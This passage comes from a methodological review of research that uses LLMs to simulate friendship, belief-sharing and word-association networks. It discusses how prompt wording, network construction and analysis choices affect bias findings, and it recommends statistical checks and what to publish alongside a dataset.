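| First | −1.18 | +1.30 |
| Last | +0.14 | −0.29 |

The model greatly exaggerated the separation of Republicans from Democrats when the vote came first in the prompt, and slightly understated it when the vote came last. The errors for Democratic personas were almost the same in both orders. Tonin and colleagues describe the effect of order as limited, which is fair for the overall pattern but not for this case. The standard errors over ten runs were at most 0.02, so repeating either prompt would not have revealed that the other led to the opposite result.

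The choice of network can also reverse a result. For the same model and settings, with the vote last, counting only mutual choices changed the errors from +0.14 and −0.29 to −1.44 and +0.76. Republican personas had picked many Democrats who didn't pick them back, and the reciprocal network left out those choices. In all five models, the parties looked more separate in the reciprocal networks than in the nomination networks.

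### The same amount of sorting around different friends

Assortativity, like the same-group ratio, can stay the same while individuals' friends change. Suppose two Democrats, Ana and Ben, each have ten friends. In one network, Ana has one Republican friend and Ben has seven. In another, Ana and Ben have swapped friends. Both networks have the same number of ties between the parties, but Ana has moved from category 1 to category 4 for Republican contacts and Ben has moved from category 4 to category 1.

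To see how often this happens, Tonin and colleagues took pairs of networks generated by the same model under different settings, with assortativity differing by less than 0.02. They then compared each persona's categories in the two networks, using absolute differences so that opposite changes wouldn't cancel out. The average difference was small for Democratic and Republican personas in Llama 3.1 70B. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was about one category for several combinations of persona and party, even when both networks had passed the structural test.

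Some of this difference may be due to chance, because two runs with the same settings can also give a persona different friends. Comparing such runs would give a baseline, like the repeated answers that Gan and colleagues collected before measuring the effect of wording. Whatever the cause, two studies could report the same assortativity and still differ on who is exposed to whom.

Tonin and colleagues also looked for errors affecting particular social groups. All five models gave too few Democratic contacts to Hispanic personas, those aged 45 to 59 and those with at least a bachelor's degree, and too few Republican contacts to those aged 75 or over. This agreement may reflect the sample, because all five models used the same 100 people, of whom only 12 were Hispanic and 7 were 75 or older. If those seven happened to have unusually many Republican friends, every model would seem to make the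 same mistake. A second sample of respondents would show whether the models cause the pattern.

### How good the survey is as a standard

The survey answers are people's impressions. Respondents may not know how their friends vote, and they may think first of people who talk about politics. The survey question also covers family, whom people don't choose, while the prompts asked only about friends.

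Turning shares into categories causes a separate problem. Category 1 means "none of them" in the survey but any share below 20% in the generated network. A Democrat whose friends are 85% Democratic and 15% Republican would probably answer 4 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans, because neither "all" nor "none" is true. A generated network with the same shares would score 5 and 1, giving errors of +1 and −1 even though the model had made no mistake.

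These false errors have the same signs as the errors measured for the Llama models and Qwen2.5 72B, so these models probably exaggerate less than the table suggests. Llama 3.1 70B probably still exaggerates, because its average errors all exceed one category. The differences between models are more reliable than the size of any one error, because every model's networks went through the same conversion. Asking people how many friends they have in each party would avoid most of these false errors.

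### Personal networks that models mostly ignore

Researchers can also use human data to test whether models react to a person's social contacts as people do. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, used three online surveys about false claims, such as the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. The surveys covered health (486 people in the US), climate change (377 in the US) and pandemic politics (708 in South Korea). Respondents said whether they believed each claim and would share it. They also described the people they talked to, including how many there were and, in some surveys, how many knew one another.

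Choi and colleagues put each respondent's demographics, attitudes and personal network into a prompt and had models answer as that person. The models included GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3. The original prompt described the personal network first, a second version described it last, and a third replaced the individual survey answers with summary scores.

In all three versions, belief and sharing were much more closely linked than they were among people. These are the rank correlations between the two:

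| | Health | Climate change | Pandemic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Original prompt | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Network described last | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Summary scores | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

People sometimes share a claim they doubt because it is funny or shows which side they are on. The simulated respondents rarely separated believing a claim from sharing it. Their answers were also much easier to predict from their profiles. A statistical model using all the profile details explained between 58% and 87% of the variation in the simulated answers, but only between 4% and 23% of the variation in people's answers.

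Part of this gap arises because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of 13 model setups before calculating these figures, which reduces noise, while each human answer came from one person. If a profile explained 25% of the variation in each setup's answers, and the rest was noise unrelated across setups, the profile would explain 81% of the variation in the averaged answers. The figures therefore don't show how predictable any single model is.

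The result about personal networks is harder to explain in this way. Choi and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much predictive power was lost:

share lost = 1 − (variation explained without it ÷ variation explained with everything)

If the full profile explains 20% of the variation and the profile without network details explains 15%, the share lost is 25%. Removing network details caused a substantial loss for people in all three surveys but little or none for the simulated respondents. Averaging would reduce noise without hiding an influence the models shared. When models gave reasons for their answers, they also often mentioned political leaning and trust in science but seldom mentioned personal networks.

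Choi and colleagues conclude that surface changes to the prompt are unlikely to fix this. Their evidence supports this conclusion for moving or summarizing the information. They didn't try other descriptions of the contacts, such as a short story about what a person's friends believe, so a more thorough rewrite might still help. For now, the result is a reason for caution about simulations in which false claims spread through a generated network. Even if the ties were realistic, the personas might pay too little attention to the people they were tied to.

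### Mathematics anxiety in students and simulated students

The earlier comparisons with human word association norms pooled many people's responses into one network. In *Math anxiety and associative knowledge structure are entwined in psychology students*, Ciringione, Franchino and colleagues (2025) built a separate network for each person and asked whether its structure was related to that person's math anxiety.

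Two groups of Italian psychology students gave three associations for each of about 40 cues, rated how positive or negative every word was, and filled in a questionnaire on mathematics anxiety. Ciringione and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each simulate 300 students doing the same tasks. They then tried to predict the questionnaire score from the number of words linked to "anxiety", the ratings of "anxiety" and "math", and in some cases the number of words linked to "math".

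| | Students, group 1 | Students, group 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 70 | 57 | 300 | 300 |
| Variation in score explained | 23.8% | 34.7% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| Average score | 49 | 52 | 74 | 62 |
| Average links to "anxiety" | 6.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Standard deviation of those links | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Students with more links to "anxiety" tended to be more anxious about mathematics. Ciringione and colleagues say this connection is absent in the models and suggest that the models lack the emotional experience that shapes human associations.

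For GPT-4o, "absent" is too strong. More links to "anxiety" went with significantly higher scores there as well, though the correlation was only 0.13, compared with 0.42 and 0.58 in the students. The simulated students also had nearly the same number of links as one another, and a correlation is bound to be weak when one of the two quantities hardly varies. A fairer comparison is how much the score rises with each extra link:

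rise per link = correlation × standard deviation of the score ÷ standard deviation of the links

This gives 2.9 and 3.4 points for the two groups of students and 2.1 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 4 points, so the relationship could be as strong as in people or close to zero. GPT-4o's networks are clearly less varied than the students' networks, and the association and fluency studies found the same lack of variety.

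The prompt may also have limited the link between the questionnaire and the associations, because it gave each simulated student a gender, age, year of study and social background, but no level of mathematics anxiety. Any link had to come from those details or from earlier answers still in the prompt. Adding an anxiety level to the profile would test whether the models can then produce the human pattern.

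Ciringione and colleagues revised their prompt several times until the responses looked more human, then used only the final version, so their 2025 study doesn't show whether another wording would change the results. A comparison with its 2023 predecessor suggests that it might change some of them. In the 2023 study, Abramski, Citraro and colleagues found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 framed mathematics negatively, with associations such as "boring". In the 2025 study, students simulated by GPT-3.5 framed it positively, whether their anxiety scores were high or low, while the real students framed it negatively. The student profiles, the rest of the prompt or a different version of GPT-3.5 could each explain why GPT-3.5's framing reversed.

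## How to test whether a bias finding survives other prompts

To test whether a bias finding depends on the prompt, a researcher needs prompts with different versions of the same question and a measure of how much the score varies when the prompt stays the same. The researcher also has to decide beforehand what result would count against the finding.

### Choosing the claim and the prompts

A bias finding can be about the sign of a score, its size, or the ranking of several models. The claim that a network links "doctor" more closely to "man" than to "woman" is about sign, so it survives if the score stays positive under other prompts. The claim that the effect size is 0.7 survives only if the score stays within a stated range. The claim that Haiku is more biased than Mistral can survive even if a new wording doubles both scores, because the ranking stays the same. Writing down the claim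 before collecting data, with a rule such as "positive under at least nine of ten prompts", stops researchers from later choosing whichever version of the claim held.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using LLMs to rate language learners' writing, recommends using six to ten paraphrases of the prompt and having two experts confirm before data collection that they are equivalent. A paraphrase that adds a criterion no longer measures the same thing, while nearly identical paraphrases make a score look more stable than it is.

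*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires all versions to share the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring. This is stricter than Kishore's rule, which would let the output format vary. The stricter rule is safer for networks because the format can affect how many responses a program extracts, and therefore how many edges the network has. Researchers can still test formats as a separate setting.

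One bad prompt can distort the test. Messing tried four wordings on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. Prompt-related differences accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies hit the length limit. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised that share to 70%, and a researcher who hadn't read them might have concluded that the models were extremely sensitive to wording.

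For the association prompt with the "sea" example, a study of gender and jobs might sort possible changes like this:

| Change to the prompt | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| "Write the first 3 words that come to mind" | Paraphrase |
| "Bread" as the example instead of "sea" | Paraphrase |
| "Hospital" as the example, with "doctor, nurse, patient" | Leave out, because it suggests the responses under study |
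| "Write 3 words with a related meaning" | Different question, because first associations need not be related in meaning |
| 5 responses instead of 3 | Separate setting, because it changes the number of edges |
| "Avoid stereotypes" | Different question, about whether an instruction reduces bias |

### A new network for every condition

Each prompt also needs to be run more than once without changes. Otherwise, random variation between runs looks like an effect of wording. For this reason, *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how changes to a prompt affect models' performance, describes its estimate of the prompt's effect as an upper bound. In a network study, each repeat must be a new network, and two per condition are the bare minimum.

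The researcher should then run every prompt with every model and setting, because one choice can reverse the effect of another. In the study by Tonin and colleagues, for example, list length reversed the effect of the vote's position.

Testing ten prompts on two models at two temperatures, with three repeats of each combination, produces 120 networks. If each network has 50 personas who choose friends one at a time, this takes 6,000 calls. LLM World of Words uses 12,282 cues with 100 calls per cue, so building 120 networks its way would take about 147 million calls. Even with only 300 cues, one model and one temperature, the ten prompts and three repeats would need 900,000 calls, although each reply is only a few words long.

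Dividing the 100 calls per cue among ten prompts would produce networks much sparser than one built from all 100 calls, even if wording had no effect. If the researcher filters out edges of weight 1, a response with a probability of 5% keeps its edge 96% of the time after 100 calls but only 9% of the time after ten. Pooling all the replies into one network avoids this, but it gives a single score and hides the differences between prompts. A better way to reduce the total number of calls is to use fewer cues and keep the number of calls per cue the same in every condition.

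### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

Generalizability theory is a statistical method that splits the variance of a set of scores by source and then predicts how reliable an average would be under another design. When several models answer several prompts several times each, every score has five parts:

score = overall mean + model + prompt + model-by-prompt + residual

The model part is how far a model's average over all prompts is above or below the overall mean. The prompt part is the shift a wording causes in every model. The model-by-prompt part is the shift a wording causes in some models more than others. The residual is the variation between identical repeats.

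A shift that affects every model equally can't change their ranking, so the prompt part drops out when the claim is about ranking. Kishore's formulas treat the learners' texts as the thing to measure and the models as raters. For a comparison of how biased the models are, the models become the thing to measure, and the formula is:

reliability = V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(model-by-prompt)/p + V(residual)/(p × r)]

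Here V is a variance, p is the number of prompts and r is the number of times each prompt is run. The result is close to 1 if another set of acceptable prompts would give nearly the same differences between models, and close to 0 if most of the differences come from the prompts or from chance.

In an invented example, each call gives one score, and the variances are 4 for model, 6 for model-by-prompt and 20 for the residual.

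| Prompts | Repeats of each | Calls per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.93 |

A hundred repeats of one prompt reduce the residual variance from 20 to 0.2 but leave the model-by-prompt variance at 6, so the reliability is 4 ÷ 10.2, or 0.39. With a single prompt, reliability cannot exceed 0.40, however many repeats are run. Ten prompts with ten repeats each also reduce the residual to 0.2, but they reduce the model-by-prompt variance to 0.6, which raises the reliability to 4 ÷ 4.8, or 0.83. Eight prompts with ten repeats each (80 calls) or 16 prompts with two repeats each (32 calls) would give a reliability of 0.80. The second design needs fewer calls but twice as many paraphrases to write and check.

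The researcher estimates the residual variance by averaging the variance between repeats of the same prompt on the same model. For the model-by-prompt variance, the researcher averages the repeats in each combination of model and prompt, then removes each model's and each prompt's average. In this example, with ten repeats, the remaining differences have a variance of about 8. Of this, 2 comes from the residual variance (20/10), and the other 6 is the model-by-prompt variance. In practice, a mixed model (a regression with several sources of random variation) does this in one step and can handle missing runs.

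If the claim is about the size of the bias, the variance due to the prompt also counts as error. If that variance is 5, for example, the reliability falls to 0.26 for one prompt with 100 repeats and to 0.75 for ten prompts with ten repeats each.

The same variances show whether one model's score is reliably positive. Suppose its average score is 3. The variance between prompts for a single model is 5 + 6 = 11.

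| Design | What the interval includes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 100 repeats | Repeats only | 2.1 to 3.9 |
| 1 prompt, 100 repeats | Repeats and prompts | −3.6 to 9.6 |
| 10 prompts, 10 repeats | Repeats and prompts | 0.8 to 5.2 |

A researcher who has only one prompt can calculate the first interval but not the second, because the data contain no information about other prompts. Collecting more data makes the first interval narrower without making it more accurate. Messing found this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers. When a single judge model with a single prompt scored 2,000 comparisons, the 95% intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained that average more often because they were wider.

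The prompt matters much more in some tasks than in others. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8%. A small pilot can show which factors account for most of the variance before the researcher pays for the full study. In that benchmark, using three prompts and three judges with no repeats cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design, with five prompts and eight repeats, cost 120 times as much and cut the error by only another 5%.

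Low reliability doesn't always mean that a bias is unstable. If every model has a strong positive score under every prompt, the sign is robust, but the models may differ so little that their ranking is mostly noise. In an example from *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) on brand recommendations, reliability with five runs was 0.96 across 250 different questions but 0.27 across five versions of one question. Żatuchin withdrew an earlier table of recommended run counts after finding that it came from synthetic data, and now advises using a pilot to set the number of runs. The method is part of a product from Żatuchin's company, so independent results would be more convincing.

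### When models and prompts are a sample

Prompts are nearly always a sample, because readers care about more than the ten wordings a researcher wrote. Models are also a sample if the study makes a claim about LLMs in general, such as that they link doctors with men, and differences between the models then add uncertainty to the result. If the study only describes three named models, the models are fixed. Messing treats models and temperatures as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately.

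In Kishore's worked example, with four prompts and three models, the reliability of the ratings was 0.93 when the models were treated as a sample and 0.98 when they were treated as fixed, but the higher figure applies only to those three models. The data are simulated, so the figures illustrate the formulas and aren't evidence about real LLMs. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used real data, with seven models scoring the same material. There, 33.4% of the variance came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and a further 32.2% came from other disagreements.

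Three models are too few to represent LLMs in general. Kishore estimated a between-model variance of 0.077 from the three models in the simulation, but the 95% interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136. Abramski and colleagues also tested three models, so their results are much better evidence about those models than about LLMs in general.

### Varying the analysis

The same problem affects choices researchers make after collecting the replies. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list these choices, find defensible alternatives to each, remove combinations that make no sense, and run the analysis with every remaining combination. A specification curve plots the results from smallest to largest, with marks underneath to show which choices produced each one.

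Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, applied this to Beffel and Neal's 2023 study of children's friendships. In that study, 677 children in 34 Chicago classrooms reported which classmates spent time together. Beffel and Neal found that helpful children had more ties, and that similarly helpful children were more likely to have a tie with each other, a form of homophily.

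Linde and colleagues varied five choices: how to handle children with no ties (three options), how to measure the difference in helpfulness (two), a parameter for shared friends (three), how to fit the statistical model (six) and the random seed (three). The combinations gave 324 analyses. The finding that helpful children had more ties held in 319 of them, but the homophily finding held in only 47. In the other 277, the 95% interval for homophily included zero.

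The choice that mattered most in the curve was how to measure the difference between two children's scores. Homophily held in 41 of the 162 analyses that used the plain difference, as the original study had, and in 6 of the 162 that used the squared difference. But not all of the other 277 results are evidence against homophily. The original study had an acceptable statistical model for 12 of the 34 classrooms, while the reanalyses had one for between 3 and 12, and fewer classrooms make the intervals wider. The 324 analyses also consist of 18 substantive analyses, each run with 18 combinations of fitting method and seed, so the share in which homophily held depends partly on how many computational settings Linde and colleagues included.

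For a bias network, the main choices are these:

| Choice | Options | Do they answer the same question? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering threshold | Keep every edge; drop weight 1; drop weights 1 and 2 | Usually |
| Edge direction, word associations | Keep the larger of the two weights; add them | Usually |
| Edge direction, friendships | One choice is enough; both must choose | No, because choosing a friend isn't the same as having one |
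| Normalisation | L1; L2; none | Unclear |
| Network measure | Average difference in activation; effect size based on ranks | No, because one measures size and the other consistency |

Linde and colleagues follow Del Giudice and Gangestad's rule that a multiverse should include only equivalent options. Options that answer different questions, or that may not be equivalent, need separate analyses. The L1 and L2 norms therefore need separate curves, especially since switching between them reversed some of Abramski and colleagues' party results.

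Separate results are also easier to interpret. Suppose a researcher builds networks from ten prompts and analyses each with two filters and two norms. These invented figures are the numbers of positive scores:

| | Keep every edge | Drop weight-1 edges |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| L2 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Thirty of the 40 scores are positive, but seven of the ten negative scores come from using L2 with the filter. Reporting only "75% positive" would leave out the cause of most of the negative scores. The 40 scores also come from only ten sets of replies, so they aren't 40 independent tests.

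Adding more analyses doesn't necessarily make the test better. Linde and colleagues cite a multiverse with 3.6 billion combinations, which Auspurg criticised for burying valid analyses among poor ones. A million analyses that each leave out one typical data point, on the other hand, would all lead to the same conclusion but test almost nothing.

A multiverse should also include the runs that failed. In another reanalysis by Linde and colleagues, LLMs classified sentences by German politicians. One model, Teuken, failed to give a usable answer more than half the time, and it failed more often for some parties than for others. Refusals could distort a bias study in the same way. If a model refused to choose friends more often for Muslim personas, deleting the refusals would remove a larger share of that group's ties.

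### Comparing networks of equal size

A prompt wording that produces more varied responses also produces a larger network. *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory* (van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer, 2010) shows that clustering and path length change with the number of nodes and the average degree, even when the same process generated the networks being compared. A difference in clustering between two prompts may therefore reflect only a difference in network size.

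The simplest remedy is to compare only the words that both networks contain and keep the same number of the strongest edges in each. But matching the human network in LLM World of Words to Haiku's, for example, would delete about four fifths of the human edges, including many of the rarer associations that distinguish people from the model. Deleting edges at random is worse because it makes a structured network look more random, as van Wijk and colleagues found. Since no method is free of bias, researchers should report the comparison both with and without matching.

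Dividing a measure by its value in a random network of the same size doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose two networks both have a clustering coefficient of 0.3 and an average degree of 10, but one has 1,000 nodes and the other 2,000. In a random network, clustering is about equal to density, which is 0.01 for the first and 0.005 for the second. The ratios are 30 and 60, although clustering is the same in both.

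### Random networks with the same degrees

Random networks are more useful for testing whether a bias score could arise just because some nodes have more edges than others. Researchers have compared real networks with random ones since 1938, when Moreno and Jennings asked 26 children at a New York training school to name three preferred dining partners each. They compared the children's network with seven random ones in which every child also made three choices. In *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2016), Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues review this history and explain why the random networks should usually keep every node's degree, or number of edges. Degrees constrain many other properties of a network, so nearly any real network looks highly structured next to one with randomly placed edges.

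*Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (2026) describes how to do this by swapping the ends of two ties. In the first section's six-person network, a swap could replace the ties Ana–Ben and Eli–Fay with Ana–Fay and Eli–Ben. Everyone keeps the same number of friends, but the number of ties between the parties rises from one to three. The method repeats these swaps many times and rejects any that would join a person to themselves or duplicate a tie.

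This network is small enough to list every possibility. There are 54 networks in which each of the six people has the same number of friends as in the original:

| Ties between the parties | Number of networks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (the original) |
| 3 | 22 |
| 5 | 29 |
| 7 | 2 |

If all 54 networks were equally likely, one as divided as the original would come up about 2% of the time. So the number of friends each person has doesn't explain the division by party.

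Larger networks have too many possible rearrangements to list, so the researcher samples them by swapping edges. *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences* (2021) tracks clustering, path length and other measures during the swaps. These measures drift away from their original values, then settle and fluctuate around new ones, so a sample taken too early would still resemble the original network.

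Friendship choices and cue–response pairs have a direction, so the swaps should keep both the number of edges leaving each node and the number arriving. *Unbiased degree-preserving randomisation of directed binary networks* (2011) reports that accepting every possible swap produces some networks too often, and gives a correction.

The random networks should also reflect how the researcher collected the data. *A Nonparametric Significance Test for Sampled Networks* (2015) warns that keeping the degrees doesn't preserve structure that sampling created. In an association network, for example, two words that were never cues can't share an edge, but swapping edges after merging the two directions could connect them. Swapping the directed edges first avoids this, because a word with no outgoing edges never gains one. If each persona saw only 12 candidates, the swaps should allow only ties the persona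 could have chosen.

Comparing a network with random versions of it doesn't show whether a bias finding holds for other prompts. A prompt that encourages stereotypes could produce a network that differs greatly from its random versions, so the researcher has to repeat the test for each prompt and report how many networks pass.

### Resampling prompts and cues

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new sample from the data, in which items can repeat or be left out, and recalculating the score. Drawing individual edges or replies treats them as independent, but all replies to one prompt share that prompt's effect. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) instead draws whole rows and whole columns of a table. Here the rows would be prompts and the columns cues.

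Suppose ten prompts and 100 cues give 1,000 scores, with a variance of 1 between prompts, 1 between cues and 8 for everything else. The correct standard error of the average is:

√(1/10 + 1/100 + 8/1,000) = 0.34

Drawing individual scores would give about 0.10, less than a third of the correct value, while drawing whole prompts and cues would give about 0.35. No bootstrap is exact for this kind of data, but Owen shows that drawing whole prompts and cues usually overstates the uncertainty slightly. This method still needs enough prompts, because resampling five captures on average only 80% of the variance between them.

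*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains how to count the data in each new sample. If the sample includes a prompt twice and a cue three times, every reply to that cue under that prompt counts six times. This method works for scores that researchers calculate separately for each cue, such as the concreteness correlations of Guilbeault and Desikan. It is a problem when researchers rebuild a network from the new sample, because a response that occurred once would count six times and pass the filter. About 37% of the cues would also be missing from each sample, which would shrink the network.

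For spreading activation, it is simpler to keep each prompt's network fixed and resample the prompts, the five gender pairs and the adjectives. Unlike the original p-values, this also accounts for the overlap among the 125 differences behind each gender score. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends Owen's method to three or more factors like these. For friendship networks, *Snowboot* (2019) provides a bootstrap that resamples people instead of ties. It suits small networks, so it can be used with a roster of 50 personas.

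### Checking which edges changed

As with the friendship networks, two networks can have the same summary measures but different edges. *Same Stats, Different Graphs (Graph Statistics and Why We Need Graph Drawings)* (2018) constructs clearly different networks with the same number of nodes, edges and triangles and the same clustering coefficient. Researchers should therefore also measure how many edges two networks share.

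The Jaccard index is the number of edges found in both networks divided by the number found in either. *Models of similarity in complex networks* also gives a weighted version, which adds up the smaller of each edge's two weights and divides by the sum of the larger ones. The two versions can disagree, as the earlier example of rewording the prompt for "woman" shows:

| Response to "woman" | Original, per 100 calls | Reworded, per 100 calls | Smaller | Larger |
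|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 60 | 45 | 45 | 60 |
| girl | 25 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| mother | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| doctor | 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 70 | 130 |

All four edges exist under both prompts, so the unweighted index is 1. The weighted index is 70/130, or 0.54, because the edge to "doctor" has six times the weight under the reworded prompt.

An overlap of 0.54 is hard to interpret without upper and lower benchmarks. The upper benchmark is the overlap between two networks generated from the same prompt. If that is also about 0.54, rewording the prompt has added nothing to the usual variation between runs. For a lower benchmark, *Network analysis reveals rare disease signatures across multiple levels of biological organization* shuffles the node labels and measures the overlap that arises by chance.

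### What an average can hide

If nine prompts give a bias score of 0 and the tenth gives 0.5, the average is 0.05. That average may be a fair summary of the prompts, but it understates the bias for people using a product built on the tenth. A study should therefore publish the score for every prompt and point out the worst. But the worst score may be partly due to chance. If ten prompts differ only through noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will on average be about 0.15 above the true value. Running the worst prompt again with new calls gives a fairer estimate of its bias.

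A researcher could pick a set of prompts that gives the desired answer. Messing cites a 2025 study of 37 text-labelling tasks by Baumann and colleagues, who found that someone choosing models and prompts this way could reverse the sign of 68% of statistically significant effects. Using a wide range of prompts makes this harder. Gan and colleagues greatly reduced their error by spreading the same number of answers over many templates, but they had written all the templates themselves. Linde and colleagues recommend registering the choices in advance and, ideally, having independent experts check them. It would also help to ask people outside the project to write some of the prompts, and to recalculate the result with each prompt left out in turn.

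When a finding fails under one prompt, its supporters can always object that the wording changed the question. Sometimes they will be right, as with Messing's faulty fifth wording. The best protection is to have people judge whether the prompts are equivalent before anyone sees the scores. If researchers find a mismatch only afterward, they should identify the words that changed the question, apply the same standard to the prompts that supported the finding, and report the results with and without the disputed prompt.

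A score can also be wrong when several models agree on it. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 LLMs rate transcripts of mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with expert judgments and pupils' progress. The models' ratings matched one another more closely than they matched the experts', and the choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the mismatch with pupils' progress. Trying more prompts would not have revealed most of that error, nor would it have revealed the errors that Tonin and colleagues found with survey answers.

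### What to publish with a dataset

- The claim, and the result that would have counted against it
- The full text of every prompt, including rejected ones, and how the researcher checked that they were equivalent
- The exact model versions, the dates of the calls, the temperature and other sampling settings, and the number of repeats
- The raw replies before cleaning, labelled by prompt and run
- The number of refusals and unusable replies for each prompt and social group
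- The code for cleaning, filtering and building the networks, with a separate edge list for each network
- The bias score for every prompt, model, setting and repeat, including any analyses that failed
- The variance due to models, prompts, their combination and repeats, with intervals
- The human data or other outside evidence used to check the score
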